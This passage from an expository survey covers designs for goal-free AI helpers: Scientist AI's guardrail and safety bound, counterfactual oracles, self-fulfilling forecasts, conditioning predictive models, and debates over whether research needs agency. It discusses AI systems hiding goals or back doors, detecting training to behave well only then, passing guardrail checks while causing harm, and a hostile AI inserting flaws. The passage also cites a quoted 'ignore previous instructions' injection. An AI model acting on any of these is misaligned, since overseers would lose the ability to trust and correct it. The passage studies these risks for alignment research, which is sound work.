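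The 2026 paper also defines consequence invariance mathematically. The definition concerns futures that share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, such as a fair coin landing heads or landing tails. Swapping heads and tails everywhere in the question must not change the probability that a consequence-invariant predictor gives. In symbols, Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every swap σ that preserves the prior and the past. A predictor would violate this condition if its answers nudged events towards heads without an equal nudge towards tails in the mirror-image case. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior always satisfies it.

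Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published prediction partly determines the odds of each move. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because it would also have to steer it to −5 in the mirror-image case. But it could steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The definition therefore rules out many hidden targets but not all. They add that the property is hard to test from a system's answers, and that they have not fully worked out how it relates to the informal rule.

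### The scaffold and the guardrail rule

The predictor only returns probabilities, and the scaffold applies rules for using them that people write and can audit. It may call other tools, withhold an answer, or choose among answers when publishing a prediction would affect the outcome.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a harmful event H if the system gives the answer and if it gives none. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α. The table shows invented cases with α = 1.

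| Chance of harm without the answer | Chance of harm with the answer | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.3 | withhold |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.7 | release |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 2.3 | withhold |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.6 | release |

The rule is strict about rare catastrophes, since it blocks an answer that makes a tiny risk ten times larger, but it is lenient about harms that are already likely. In the last row, the answer adds 15 percentage points of risk and is still allowed, so designers would need a lower threshold for such cases.

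Small increases can also add up. If ten answers each double the odds of harm, each one raises the log-odds by about 0.7 and passes the check, but together they take the probability from 0.001 to about 0.51. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and set a separate limit, A_safe, for the whole period of use. One way to stay within that limit is to divide it among the answers. If the limit is 1 and the increases add up, each of ten answers could use 0.1. Bengio and colleagues leave the details of this kind of scheme to future work. They also assume that staying silent is the safe option, which may be false in a hospital or a power station.

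The same check can apply to an agent's proposed actions. The 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues adds a step for vague safety rules. The system would consider several plausible interpretations of a rule and block an action that probably violates at least one of them. For example, a rule against weakening human oversight might or might not cover deleting old logs, and the guardrail would block the deletion if it probably violates the stricter interpretation.

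People still have to define H. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that H can be imperfect here because training does not optimise the predictor against it. This is a good reply when the predictor answers questions for people, but it is less convincing when the guardrail surrounds a superintelligent agent, because the agent may search for actions that pass the check but do damage that H leaves out. The guardrail may also have to predict the effects of actions as well as the agent can.

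### The bound on dangerous predictors

The guardrail gets its estimates of harm from the predictor, so if the predictor consistently underestimated harm, the guardrail would approve the predictor's dangerous answers. The main theorem in the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a predictor.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with a system that never answers. They then sort all possible predictors into loss bands, groups with nearly the same score on the training objective, and use two quantities to describe what happens inside the bands.

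- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average across all bands cannot exceed that either. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem is just algebra once one accepts the limit C_bad. The strength of the guarantee depends on how large C_bad and R_shell are.

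Suppose at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, so R_shell is 10⁻⁹. If training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the probability of getting one is at most one in a million. If training can make them a billion times more common, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1. A tiny R_shell therefore gives a useful bound only if C_bad is also limited.

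They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. To cause it, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical exchanges with each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

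However, mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. For example, a predictor might learn to underrate harms that build up slowly, and this one flaw could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band had the flaw, R_shell would be at least 0.01. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the gap between the two results shows that R_shell depends heavily on how errors are related, which nobody has measured for this design.

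An appendix generalises the argument by treating a predictor's errors as a direction in a high-dimensional space. If the space has 10,000 dimensions, 100 of which matter for some harm, and errors point in random directions, the harmful dimensions account for 1 per cent of the total squared error on average. If danger requires 5 per cent, the appendix's formula puts the chance of reaching that share below 10⁻⁸⁹. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, this assumes that errors spread evenly. If the training objective barely penalises errors in the harmful dimensions, they might typically account for 5 per cent, and the formula would give no protection.

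The case for a small C_bad rests on consequence invariance. Training rewards accuracy and never rewards harmful results, so it does not directly select for dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if whatever makes them dangerous also makes them more accurate. For example, networks that plan internally might be better at predicting people who plan, and might also be more likely to contain goals. Comparing only predictors in the same loss band removes some of this effect, because they all score about equally well on the training objective, but it does not remove any tendency of training to favour one way of being accurate over another.

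To look for evidence against the bound, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones in narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if researchers found none. Random networks almost never predict well, so it would be especially hard to estimate the share of dangerous ones among those that do. Bengio and colleagues also suggest checking whether features that affect training, such as gradients, can identify the dangerous predictors within a band. If so, C_bad may be large.

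LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The theorem doesn't give a figure for this chance. The chance is extremely small if the product of R_shell and C_bad is extremely small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

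People who doubt the claim about C_bad can rely on a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior's answers would be safe behind the guardrail, the predictor's answers will eventually be safe too. But this doesn't guarantee the safety of a predictor whose training stops early, as all real training does.

### Getting the predictor to report what it has learned

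A network can contain information that does not show up in its answers. For example, a model's internal calculations may register a back door in an agent's code. If developers trained the model on the verdicts of human reviewers who miss such back doors, it may still answer that the code is safe, as a reviewer would. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned, which researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

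Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a serious problem for any argument that relies on an AI system's honesty. Scientist AI approaches it by distinguishing claims from facts. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about the design, says the aim is to ask what is probably true instead of what a human would say next. People could ask whether a piece of code contains a back door, and separately whether a reviewer would say it does.

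The Explainer is a further check. It has to put into words the statements an answer relies on, and training rewards those statements only if they help with prediction. Bengio and colleagues argue that a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would lead to inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

Scientist AI's proponents do not claim to have solved eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), since a network may hold information that it cannot express as statements. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a partial solution is enough for safety. He says the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that people can trust the statements it makes with high confidence.

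Evidence that a guardrail fails to use can do as much harm as a lie. If back doors are rare, a predictor that doesn't use its internal evidence of one may return a probability close to the usual rate, such as 0.001, and the guardrail would approve the code. Bengio and colleagues expect such confident errors to become rare as training continues. They also argue that a hidden optimiser in the weights would have to show up in the explanations or underestimate harm in a coordinated way, and that their bound makes coordinated underestimation unlikely. But missing a single back door requires no coordination, and one may be enough to cause serious harm if the code belongs to a superintelligent agent.

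### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Someone would have to contextualize an enormous amount of text, most likely with the help of existing language models. Those models could label claims as facts, and an attacker could try to cause such errors. Bengio and colleagues recommend more cautious answers where the data may contain them.

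The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, or honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. If the data contain too little information to show how a new kind of agent could fail, even a predictor that perfectly matches the ideal posterior will miss the failure.

The theorem covers goals in the weights, so it does not establish whether an agent that someone builds by putting the predictor in a loop is safe. It also does not cover interacting predictors, so it cannot yet support an arrangement like Drexler's, in which many systems check one another.

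The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks through the text of a query, though contextualization should help against them. If a document tells the system to ignore its previous instructions, the system would treat this as a fact about what the document says. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, because an attacker could still target the training data or the software that contextualizes them.

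*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a commentary by an outside critic, makes two broader objections, that a successful Scientist AI would lead to the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI and that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. The first objection is strongest against systems that turn predictions into actions, which the 2026 theorem does not cover. To apply it to the predictor alone, a critic would have to explain why training on fixed data would favour dangerous predictors, that is, why C_bad should be large. The critic also doubts that an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 design partly avoids this difficulty because its predictor models the system's published answers along with other events.

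### LawZero's progress

LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025). In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments gave it C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. In November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described LawZero's honest AI as still under construction.

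LawZero's list of research includes an experiment on existing language models. The researchers disturbed the internal activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, while the models processed a particular sentence. They either set some activations to zero, as the training technique dropout does, or added random noise. They then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. All the models could locate the disturbance easily, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to tell dropout from noise.

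Since developers use dropout mainly in training, a model might be able to detect that it is being trained, regardless of the text it receives. This is a reason to worry about agents that behave well only while developers can still change them. It supports the motivation for Scientist AI but does not test whether contextualization or consequence-invariant training works.

For the short term, Bengio and colleagues proposed adapting existing language models to act as guardrails that explain their risk estimates. Such a guardrail could be ready much sooner than the full system, but it would start from a model trained to imitate people and could inherit their goals. The full design avoids this by training the predictor from scratch, which costs more and takes longer. To test the approach more cheaply, Bengio and colleagues suggested that researchers continue training a pre-trained language model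 with the Scientist AI objective on contextualized data and see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

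## Oracles and language models used as predictors

Scientist AI would need a new training method and a large amount of specially prepared data. Two older designs need less: oracles, which only answer questions, and ordinary language models used to predict text. But an oracle's answer can change the thing it describes, and a language model asked for excellent work may predict what a hostile AI would write.

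### Forecasts that make themselves true

Developers can train a forecaster with a proper scoring rule, which gives the forecaster its best expected score when it reports what it believes. The training objective of most language models is one such rule. But honesty is guaranteed to give the best expected score only if forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that can affect outcomes.

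In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability of a run is p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
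| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if publishing it makes it accurate. In this example, the fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The 60 per cent forecast is unstable. If the newspaper starts at 50 per cent and keeps revising its forecast to match the new chance, the forecast falls to 10 per cent. If it starts at 70, the forecast rises to 90. The two stable forecasts are both perfectly accurate, but the bank probably survives with one and probably fails with the other.

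Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast. Both score 0.82 on average under the quadratic scoring rule, which awards twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of its probabilities for both outcomes. A forecaster that chose its report purely to maximise its expected score would instead publish 100 per cent. It would expect to score about 0.89, because the panic would make a run nearly certain and therefore easy to predict. The forecast would be 5.4 percentage points too high, and it would probably destroy the bank.

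Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistency as they like, but they can't do this with three or more outcomes. In simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

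These results concern a forecaster that takes its own influence into account. If developers instead repeatedly retrain a forecaster on the outcomes that followed its earlier forecasts, it ends up at or near a self-consistent forecast. In the bank example, the starting point would determine which one. Scientist AI's rule of consequence invariance removes any reward for steering the outcome, but somebody still has to decide whether to publish 10 or 90 per cent.

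### An oracle scored only on unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the forecast's influence from the score. They pessimistically assume that the oracle is an arbitrarily intelligent system that wants reward and would manipulate its users to get it, which makes it an agent. They aim to arrange its rewards so that manipulation doesn't increase them.

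In their counterfactual oracle, people ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit next quarter. The oracle answers, and a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives nothing and is switched off before anyone reads what it wrote. With I equal to 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S a proper scoring rule, the reward is

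R = I × S(outcome, answer).

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is its prediction of what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram. The oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world because its reward no longer depends on what happens there.

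If the bank had a 15 per cent chance of a run without a published forecast (an invented figure), the oracle would answer 15 per cent. Publishing this would lower the actual chance to about 12.5 per cent, so the answer would be slightly too high for people who read it. But the question now has one best answer, and the oracle could not increase its reward by frightening depositors.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of that fixed profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure, so publishing a prediction of 6 raised a profit of 6 to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, for which it received no feedback.

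The mismatch is useful for some questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted outcome. A laboratory might ask how likely its new agent is to escape from a test environment this year. If the oracle gives a high figure, the laboratory can fix the environment and make an escape less likely than the oracle predicted.

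The main restriction is that someone must be able to score the answer after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if people test the treatment when its answer is hidden. In alignment research, a laboratory could ask whether a new training method will reduce lying on a certain test, provided it would run the experiment anyway. It could not sensibly ask whether a superintelligent agent would stay safe after release, because scoring the answer would require releasing the agent. The laboratory also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, since the first might then predict a world where people read the second one's answer.

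Training with erasures also takes time. If an oracle needs feedback on 1,000 answers to become accurate, and gets it only on the one answer in 100 that is hidden, people have to ask it roughly 100,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses to compute its answer, so people never lose a real answer.

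Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers they consider safe. It suits decisions about which research to fund. The oracle picks a project from the list, and the funders support both that project and another chosen at random. They then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Because the reward depends on the effects of the oracle's advice, this design breaks the rule of consequence invariance and relies entirely on the safety of the list. Answers that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. An oracle with 5 bits can pick one of 32 projects, but if two oracles each supply 5 bits of a longer answer, there are 1,024 possible answers, and people may not have checked them all.

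### Models that imitate agents

A language model can produce whole research papers, and its developers can score its predictions without waiting for future events because they train it on text that already exists. In 2022, a writer known as Janus argued in *Simulators* that researchers had misdescribed such models by asking whether they were agents, tools or oracles.

Janus compares a model trained only to predict text to the laws of physics. The laws determine how a person moves and how a rock falls, but they don't have the person's goals. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text "simulacra". A character may plan a robbery over several pages, but if the scene changes, the character disappears, and nothing in the model acts to keep it. The model can write the detective as readily as the thief, and it can give both competent plans in the same story.

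*Simulators* uses the term "prediction orthogonality thesis" for the general claim that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. As with Scientist AI, training on a fixed body of text gives the model no direct incentive to control its prompt. This is a reason to expect that the weights encode no goals beyond prediction.

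On this view, a goal can belong to a character that the model infers from the text, as well as to the model, the scaffold or the user. This can happen even if nobody asked for a character with that goal, so someone who wants a trustworthy helper needs to know which character is writing.

### Asking for research from a better world

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) base a plan for alignment research on this picture in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. In their account, the model treats a prompt as evidence about the world, infers what kind of world would contain that text, and predicts what else would appear there. Researchers could therefore describe a world in which people have done excellent alignment research and have the model predict what those people wrote.

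In a small trial, Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model continued with text stating that there is no single solution, which is probably what a real article with that heading would contain. When they added to the heading that this was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The added detail changed what kind of document the model predicted, but gave no assurance that the document was right.

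This limitation is built into the method because researchers can condition the model on observations, such as an article, a date or an endorsement, but not directly on the fact that a solution works. Scientist AI is meant to remove this limitation by letting researchers ask about facts separately from claims. Hubinger and colleagues instead ask what people can safely do with a predictor without solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

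They suggest giving the model better observations. Developers could attach a date and web address to every training document, then ask the model for a post dated 2030 on a respected research forum. They could also train on documents in chronological order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text. Without such measures, the model may write fiction about the future. In their informal tests, an earlier GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper excerpts to be fake when they were dated after 2022, even if it accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates.

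If the method works, the model could go beyond imitating existing researchers and predict what a large team that has never existed would produce after years of uninterrupted work. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the method could achieve at most what a group of highly capable people could under perfect conditions in a period such as five years. They hope this will be enough to align the next, more powerful systems.

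### When the likeliest author is a hostile AI

The most serious failure they identify arises when the model predicts accurately. The players in an exceptionally strong chess game were almost certainly human in 1990, but by 2022 they were most likely computers. As AI improves, it also becomes the most likely author of exceptional research, and the AI that the model predicts might be misaligned. A hostile system could publish a plausible alignment proposal that contains a deliberate flaw. A model that predicted this proposal would pass the flaw on to its users without having any goal of deceiving them.

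The risk depends on how improbable the request is. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile superintelligence already existing, and that the superintelligence, if it exists, would certainly publish whatever the researchers ask for. All the numbers here are invented.

| What researchers ask for | Chance that humans produce it | Resulting chance that a hostile AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
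| A useful partial result | 1 in 20 | about 2% |
| A full solution within a year | 1 in 10,000 | about 91% |

The second figure is so high because the hostile AI would be ten times as likely to exist as a human solution. It also depends heavily on the assumption that this AI would always publish the requested text, which Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge is not fully true. If the AI did so only once in 100 cases, the figure would fall from 91 per cent to about 9.

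For this to matter, the predictor only has to represent the possibility that hostile AIs exist and might try to manipulate people. It doesn't have to be superintelligent or trained on text by a hostile AI. Hubinger and colleagues also see a circularity. Predicting the future is fairly safe if misaligned AI is unlikely in that future, but researchers need the help most when misaligned AI is likely, which is also when they can trust the predictions least.

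Their first group of remedies changes the world that the model predicts. Researchers could add news that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, or even that some alignment researchers have survived a nuclear war and are still working. Either event would make later AI development less likely. But neither rules out a hostile AI that already exists and has faked the evidence, so the risk can't fall below the probability of such an AI. Training only on older text would lower that minimum but would discard recent data. Researchers could instead describe a world where developers build AI by a safer method, but the researchers would need to know that method.

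Another approach is to remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns to predict only human authors. The filter would have to be nearly perfect, and a superintelligent system could persuade humans to write what it wanted. Researchers could also accept only proofs that a computer can check, but Hubinger and colleagues think this would exclude nearly everything they want from the model.

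Researchers can instead make many separate requests for modest results, each of which is safer than one request for a breakthrough. But they can't simply feed each result into the next request, because a year of progress that appears overnight would itself suggest that an AI produced it. The risks also add up across requests. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of returning a hostile AI's work, 100 requests have a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Hubinger and colleagues recommend raising the difficulty gradually and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since harder requests would then add danger without benefit.

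Language models used as predictors could also make self-fulfilling predictions. A model's predictions don't affect the historical text it is trained on, so its training doesn't determine whether it will account for its own influence when it predicts the future. If it does, it might favour outcomes that are easy to predict. Hubinger and colleagues adapt the counterfactual oracle to address this. People would commit in advance to ignore the model's answer whenever a random number generator produced a certain number, and the prompt would state that it had produced that number. But other AI systems in the predicted world might still anticipate the answer and act on it, so Hubinger and colleagues think the prompt would probably have to describe a world without powerful AI.

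### Whether today's assistants are still predictors

The plan was designed for models that predict text, but the public mostly uses assistants that developers have trained further with rewards. This training may leave the model a predictor and act like a very long prompt, selecting a helpful character from among those the model could already predict. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

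This hypothesis has some mathematical support. If developers penalise the model for moving too far from its original probabilities, the ideal result of training is a Bayesian update of the original model. Real training may not reach this ideal. It could also turn the model itself into a planner by reusing the machinery that predicts planners. Even if the hypothesis is true, developers can't tell from a reward for helpfulness which character it has selected, because "a helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn the same score.

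Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend an updated version of the picture in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a person using a chatbot is dealing with something like a character in a story the model is writing. They support this with evidence about how assistants behave, how models generalise from training, and what researchers have found inside the networks.

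Anthropic, which develops the Claude assistants, is confident that this explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that the explanation is complete. Later training might also give a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and an agency of its own that doesn't belong to any character. Longer and more intensive training might also make future models less like characters. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues noted that pretraining then used the vast majority of the computing power, and they supposed that later training mostly directed abilities the model already had. Their argument applies less as later training takes up a larger share of the computing power.

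The two works also give nearly opposite advice. Hubinger and colleagues want models to predict humans and avoid predicting AI systems. An assistant that presents itself as an AI goes against this advice. Marks and colleagues accept the AI character and recommend adding examples of good AI systems to the training data, so that the model has better characters to draw on. This may well produce a more trustworthy assistant. But if the Assistant chooses its words to achieve something for the user, people who consult it are relying on an agent, whether the goal belongs to the character or to the underlying network. The persona selection model therefore supports using well-behaved agents as helpers more than it supports using helpers without goals.

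### What a predictor could contribute and how to check it

The early contributions would be modest. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that predicts one alignment researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Having that researcher always at their best could speed up brainstorming, experiment design, criticism of arguments and programming. The model would mainly save time compared with researchers working alone. The predicted people would also only need to work out a solution, which people in the real world would then put into practice.

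The comparison with agents is closer. A predictor can plan by predicting what people would plan, but Hubinger and colleagues see a serious problem with long chains of reasoning. The best way for a human to divide up a task may not suit the model, because its strengths are different. An agent trained to manage its own reasoning could do better with the same underlying ability.

Researchers can check a predictor's proofs and experiments directly. A general argument that some training method will work on superintelligent agents is much harder to check, because the predictor is predicting what the imagined authors would write, including their mistakes. Developers could test the overall approach of using predictors for research by training a model on text up to a certain date, asking it for later research and comparing its answers with what people went on to discover. Success would be good evidence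 that the approach works on ordinary research problems, but weak evidence that it can produce a sound solution that no human has yet found, which is where the risk of predicting a hostile author is highest.

Researchers would also need to know that the network really is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues think it is easier to train a network to have the intended goal here than with other kinds of training, because "predict the data" is a much simpler goal to learn than "satisfy human preferences". If the training fails, they put little trust in spot checks to reveal it, since a deceptive model could risk a false answer on the one question that mattered, which might go unchecked. Many of the predictions would also describe imagined worlds, so there would be nothing to compare them with. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want tools to inspect the network's internal workings.

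Before releasing a new agent, its developers could ask the predictor what cameras and news reports would show a year later. If it predicts disaster, they have a strong reason to keep the agent switched off. If it predicts a thriving world, they learn much less, because an agent that had taken control might also control the cameras.

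## The view that useful help requires agency

In the designs described so far, a helper makes estimates, and people or ordinary code decide what to do with them. Critics think a helper can make alignment substantially easier only if it chooses things for their effects, which would make it an agent even if its designers didn't call it one. If the critics are right, human researchers would achieve little more with a goal-free helper than they would alone, and anyone who wanted more help would have to accept the risks of an agent.

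### Research as goal-directed work

The first argument is that an AI system able to do research well would have to choose each step for what it will lead to, as human researchers do. For example, a researcher who wants to know why an AI system lies may have to spend months picking a question, guessing at answers, designing and building an experiment, noticing that it isn't working and trying something else.

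In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. They started from Ngo's suggestion that AI systems could become much better than people at alignment research before they become good at seeking power. They compared alignment research with proving theorems, the most favourable case for a helper without goals. Yudkowsky said that even mathematicians pursue goals, since they prove small theorems on the way to large ones. But he accepted that a system might prove theorems somewhat beyond human reach by memorising a great many shallow patterns, with an outer program to direct the search. Software could then check the proofs.

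Science is harder to do this way. People have to judge the results because software can't, and the system has to form hypotheses about the real world. Someone also has to think up experiments. Yudkowsky describes this as planning, because it means searching for a set-up whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is true. He thinks alignment research is even more dangerous, since it involves writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail.

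Yudkowsky claims that the first capable scientist that training finds is likely to be an agent, not that every possible scientist must be one. A system trained to drive red cars will be very close to being able to drive blue ones, even if it never does so, because the two skills are nearly the same. Training that makes a system good at planning experiments may likewise make it good at planning in general, including planning how to evade its overseers. He points out that humans evolved by chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and later used the same brains to build nuclear power plants.

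Ngo replies that evolution selected humans for surviving and gaining power, and hardly at all for doing science. An AI system trained mainly on science could have the opposite strengths. For example, it might be excellent at experiments lasting a few days but lose track of its task after a week, because its training never rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky doubts that such limits would hold. He recalls a language model that learned to use about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) of context and could then handle about 4,000.

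*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* adds that AI systems have met several grand challenges, including chess, with far less generality than people expected. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about which tasks need a general agent. It is weaker evidence about research, because an investigation into why a model lies, for example, lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of chess.

Drexler's division of work into bounded services suggests another reply. One service could search the literature, another could write code and a third could look for errors, while people kept the overall goal. The difficulty is connecting the tasks. A strange result from the coding service might mean that the team has asked the wrong question, and somebody has to understand the whole project to notice.

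Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to assist human researchers. Their method of choosing experiments by expected information gain directly answers Yudkowsky's point about planning, because the predictor only supplies probabilities and receives no reward if the experiment goes well.

This works for one experiment at a time, but much of research is preparation. Suppose a team could build a probe in a month that reads a model's internal state. Building it would reveal nothing about why the model lies, so its expected information gain is zero, but it would make every later experiment far more informative. A team that always took the most informative next step would never build the probe. Someone has to score whole sequences of steps to see its value. With 50 options at each of six steps, there are about 15.6 billion sequences. People can suggest a few and ask the predictor to compare them.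 Finding a good one that nobody has suggested requires a search for sequences with good results, which is what Yudkowsky means by planning.

How much this matters depends on how useful the helper has to be. Yudkowsky was looking for a "pivotal act", his term for something an AI could do to stop other people from building an AI that destroys the world. He accepts that a system that does science only on observations it had no part in producing may be less dangerous than an active scientist, but he can't think of a pivotal act that uses only this ability. Scientist AI's predictor would work in close to this way. A helper could fall far short of a pivotal act and still save alignment researchers years of work, so the argument is stronger against the hope that a predictor will solve alignment by itself than against the claim that it would make alignment substantially easier than it is for people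 working alone.

### Plans that are dangerous whoever carries them out

In a 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky argued that displaying a plan instead of carrying it out leaves most of the difficulty in place. For a hard problem, no program can score every possible action and report the best one. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can work out what a given sequence of moves will do. Even so, it took about 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. On harder problems, a planner has to settle for a good answer, and which one it finds depends on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for.

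This difficulty also applies to getting plans from Scientist AI, whose designers require every question to have a single best answer. A question about a probability can meet this requirement, but a request for a plan to find out why a model lies can't, because thousands of different plans would work.

Explaining the plan is another problem. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence, people can't check for themselves what it will do. They might ask for plans whose predicted consequences they will understand and believe, but the tool would then be selecting words for their effect on the reader. In one example from the 2012 discussion, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool tells him he will certainly die soon. This leads him to kill himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

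*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* replies that the program in this example is an agent. A tool would tend to find the answer and choose how to present it in two separate processes, so it would not optimise the presentation to make the answer come true. Keeping these processes separate is a sensible rule for designers, but training a tool on users' approval would break it, since approval depends on the presentation as well as the answer.

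By 2021 Yudkowsky was making the point more generally. His transcript with Ngo includes a thought experiment about a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but its outputs could include instructions for killing anyone who would interfere. He concludes that the danger comes from the strength of the search. If a superintelligence designs a dangerous molecule, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the design to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email.

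Ngo asks about a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky accepts that this would be somewhat safer, but says that anyone could give it the real world as its hypothetical. He adds that the danger depends on how hard the plan is to find. A one-line program can safely print an instruction telling Ngo to save the world, because producing that sentence takes no search, but the sentence doesn't help him do it.

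*What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a partly fictionalised dialogue between the blogger Raemon and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It applies this to an honest oracle that people ask for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth argues that most plans that would work involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources conflict with what people value, even before any agent chooses among the plans. Raemon imagines a researcher who would inspect the plans and reject the bad ones, but doubts that people could recognise all the bad ones.

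An example with invented numbers shows how good the inspection would have to be. Suppose that 101 of every million possible plans would cure cancer, but only one of these is acceptable and 100 would do serious harm. A working plan picked at random is harmful 99 per cent of the time. If reviewers catch 95 of the 100 harmful plans, five are left for every acceptable one, so a plan that passes review is still harmful 83 per cent of the time. Reviewers would have to catch 99.9 per cent of the harmful plans to bring this down to about 9 per cent.

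Some of the harmful plans may turn the tool into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of its user's most powerful resources. If users ask for the most effective plan within their means, the AI may propose one that it would carry out itself.

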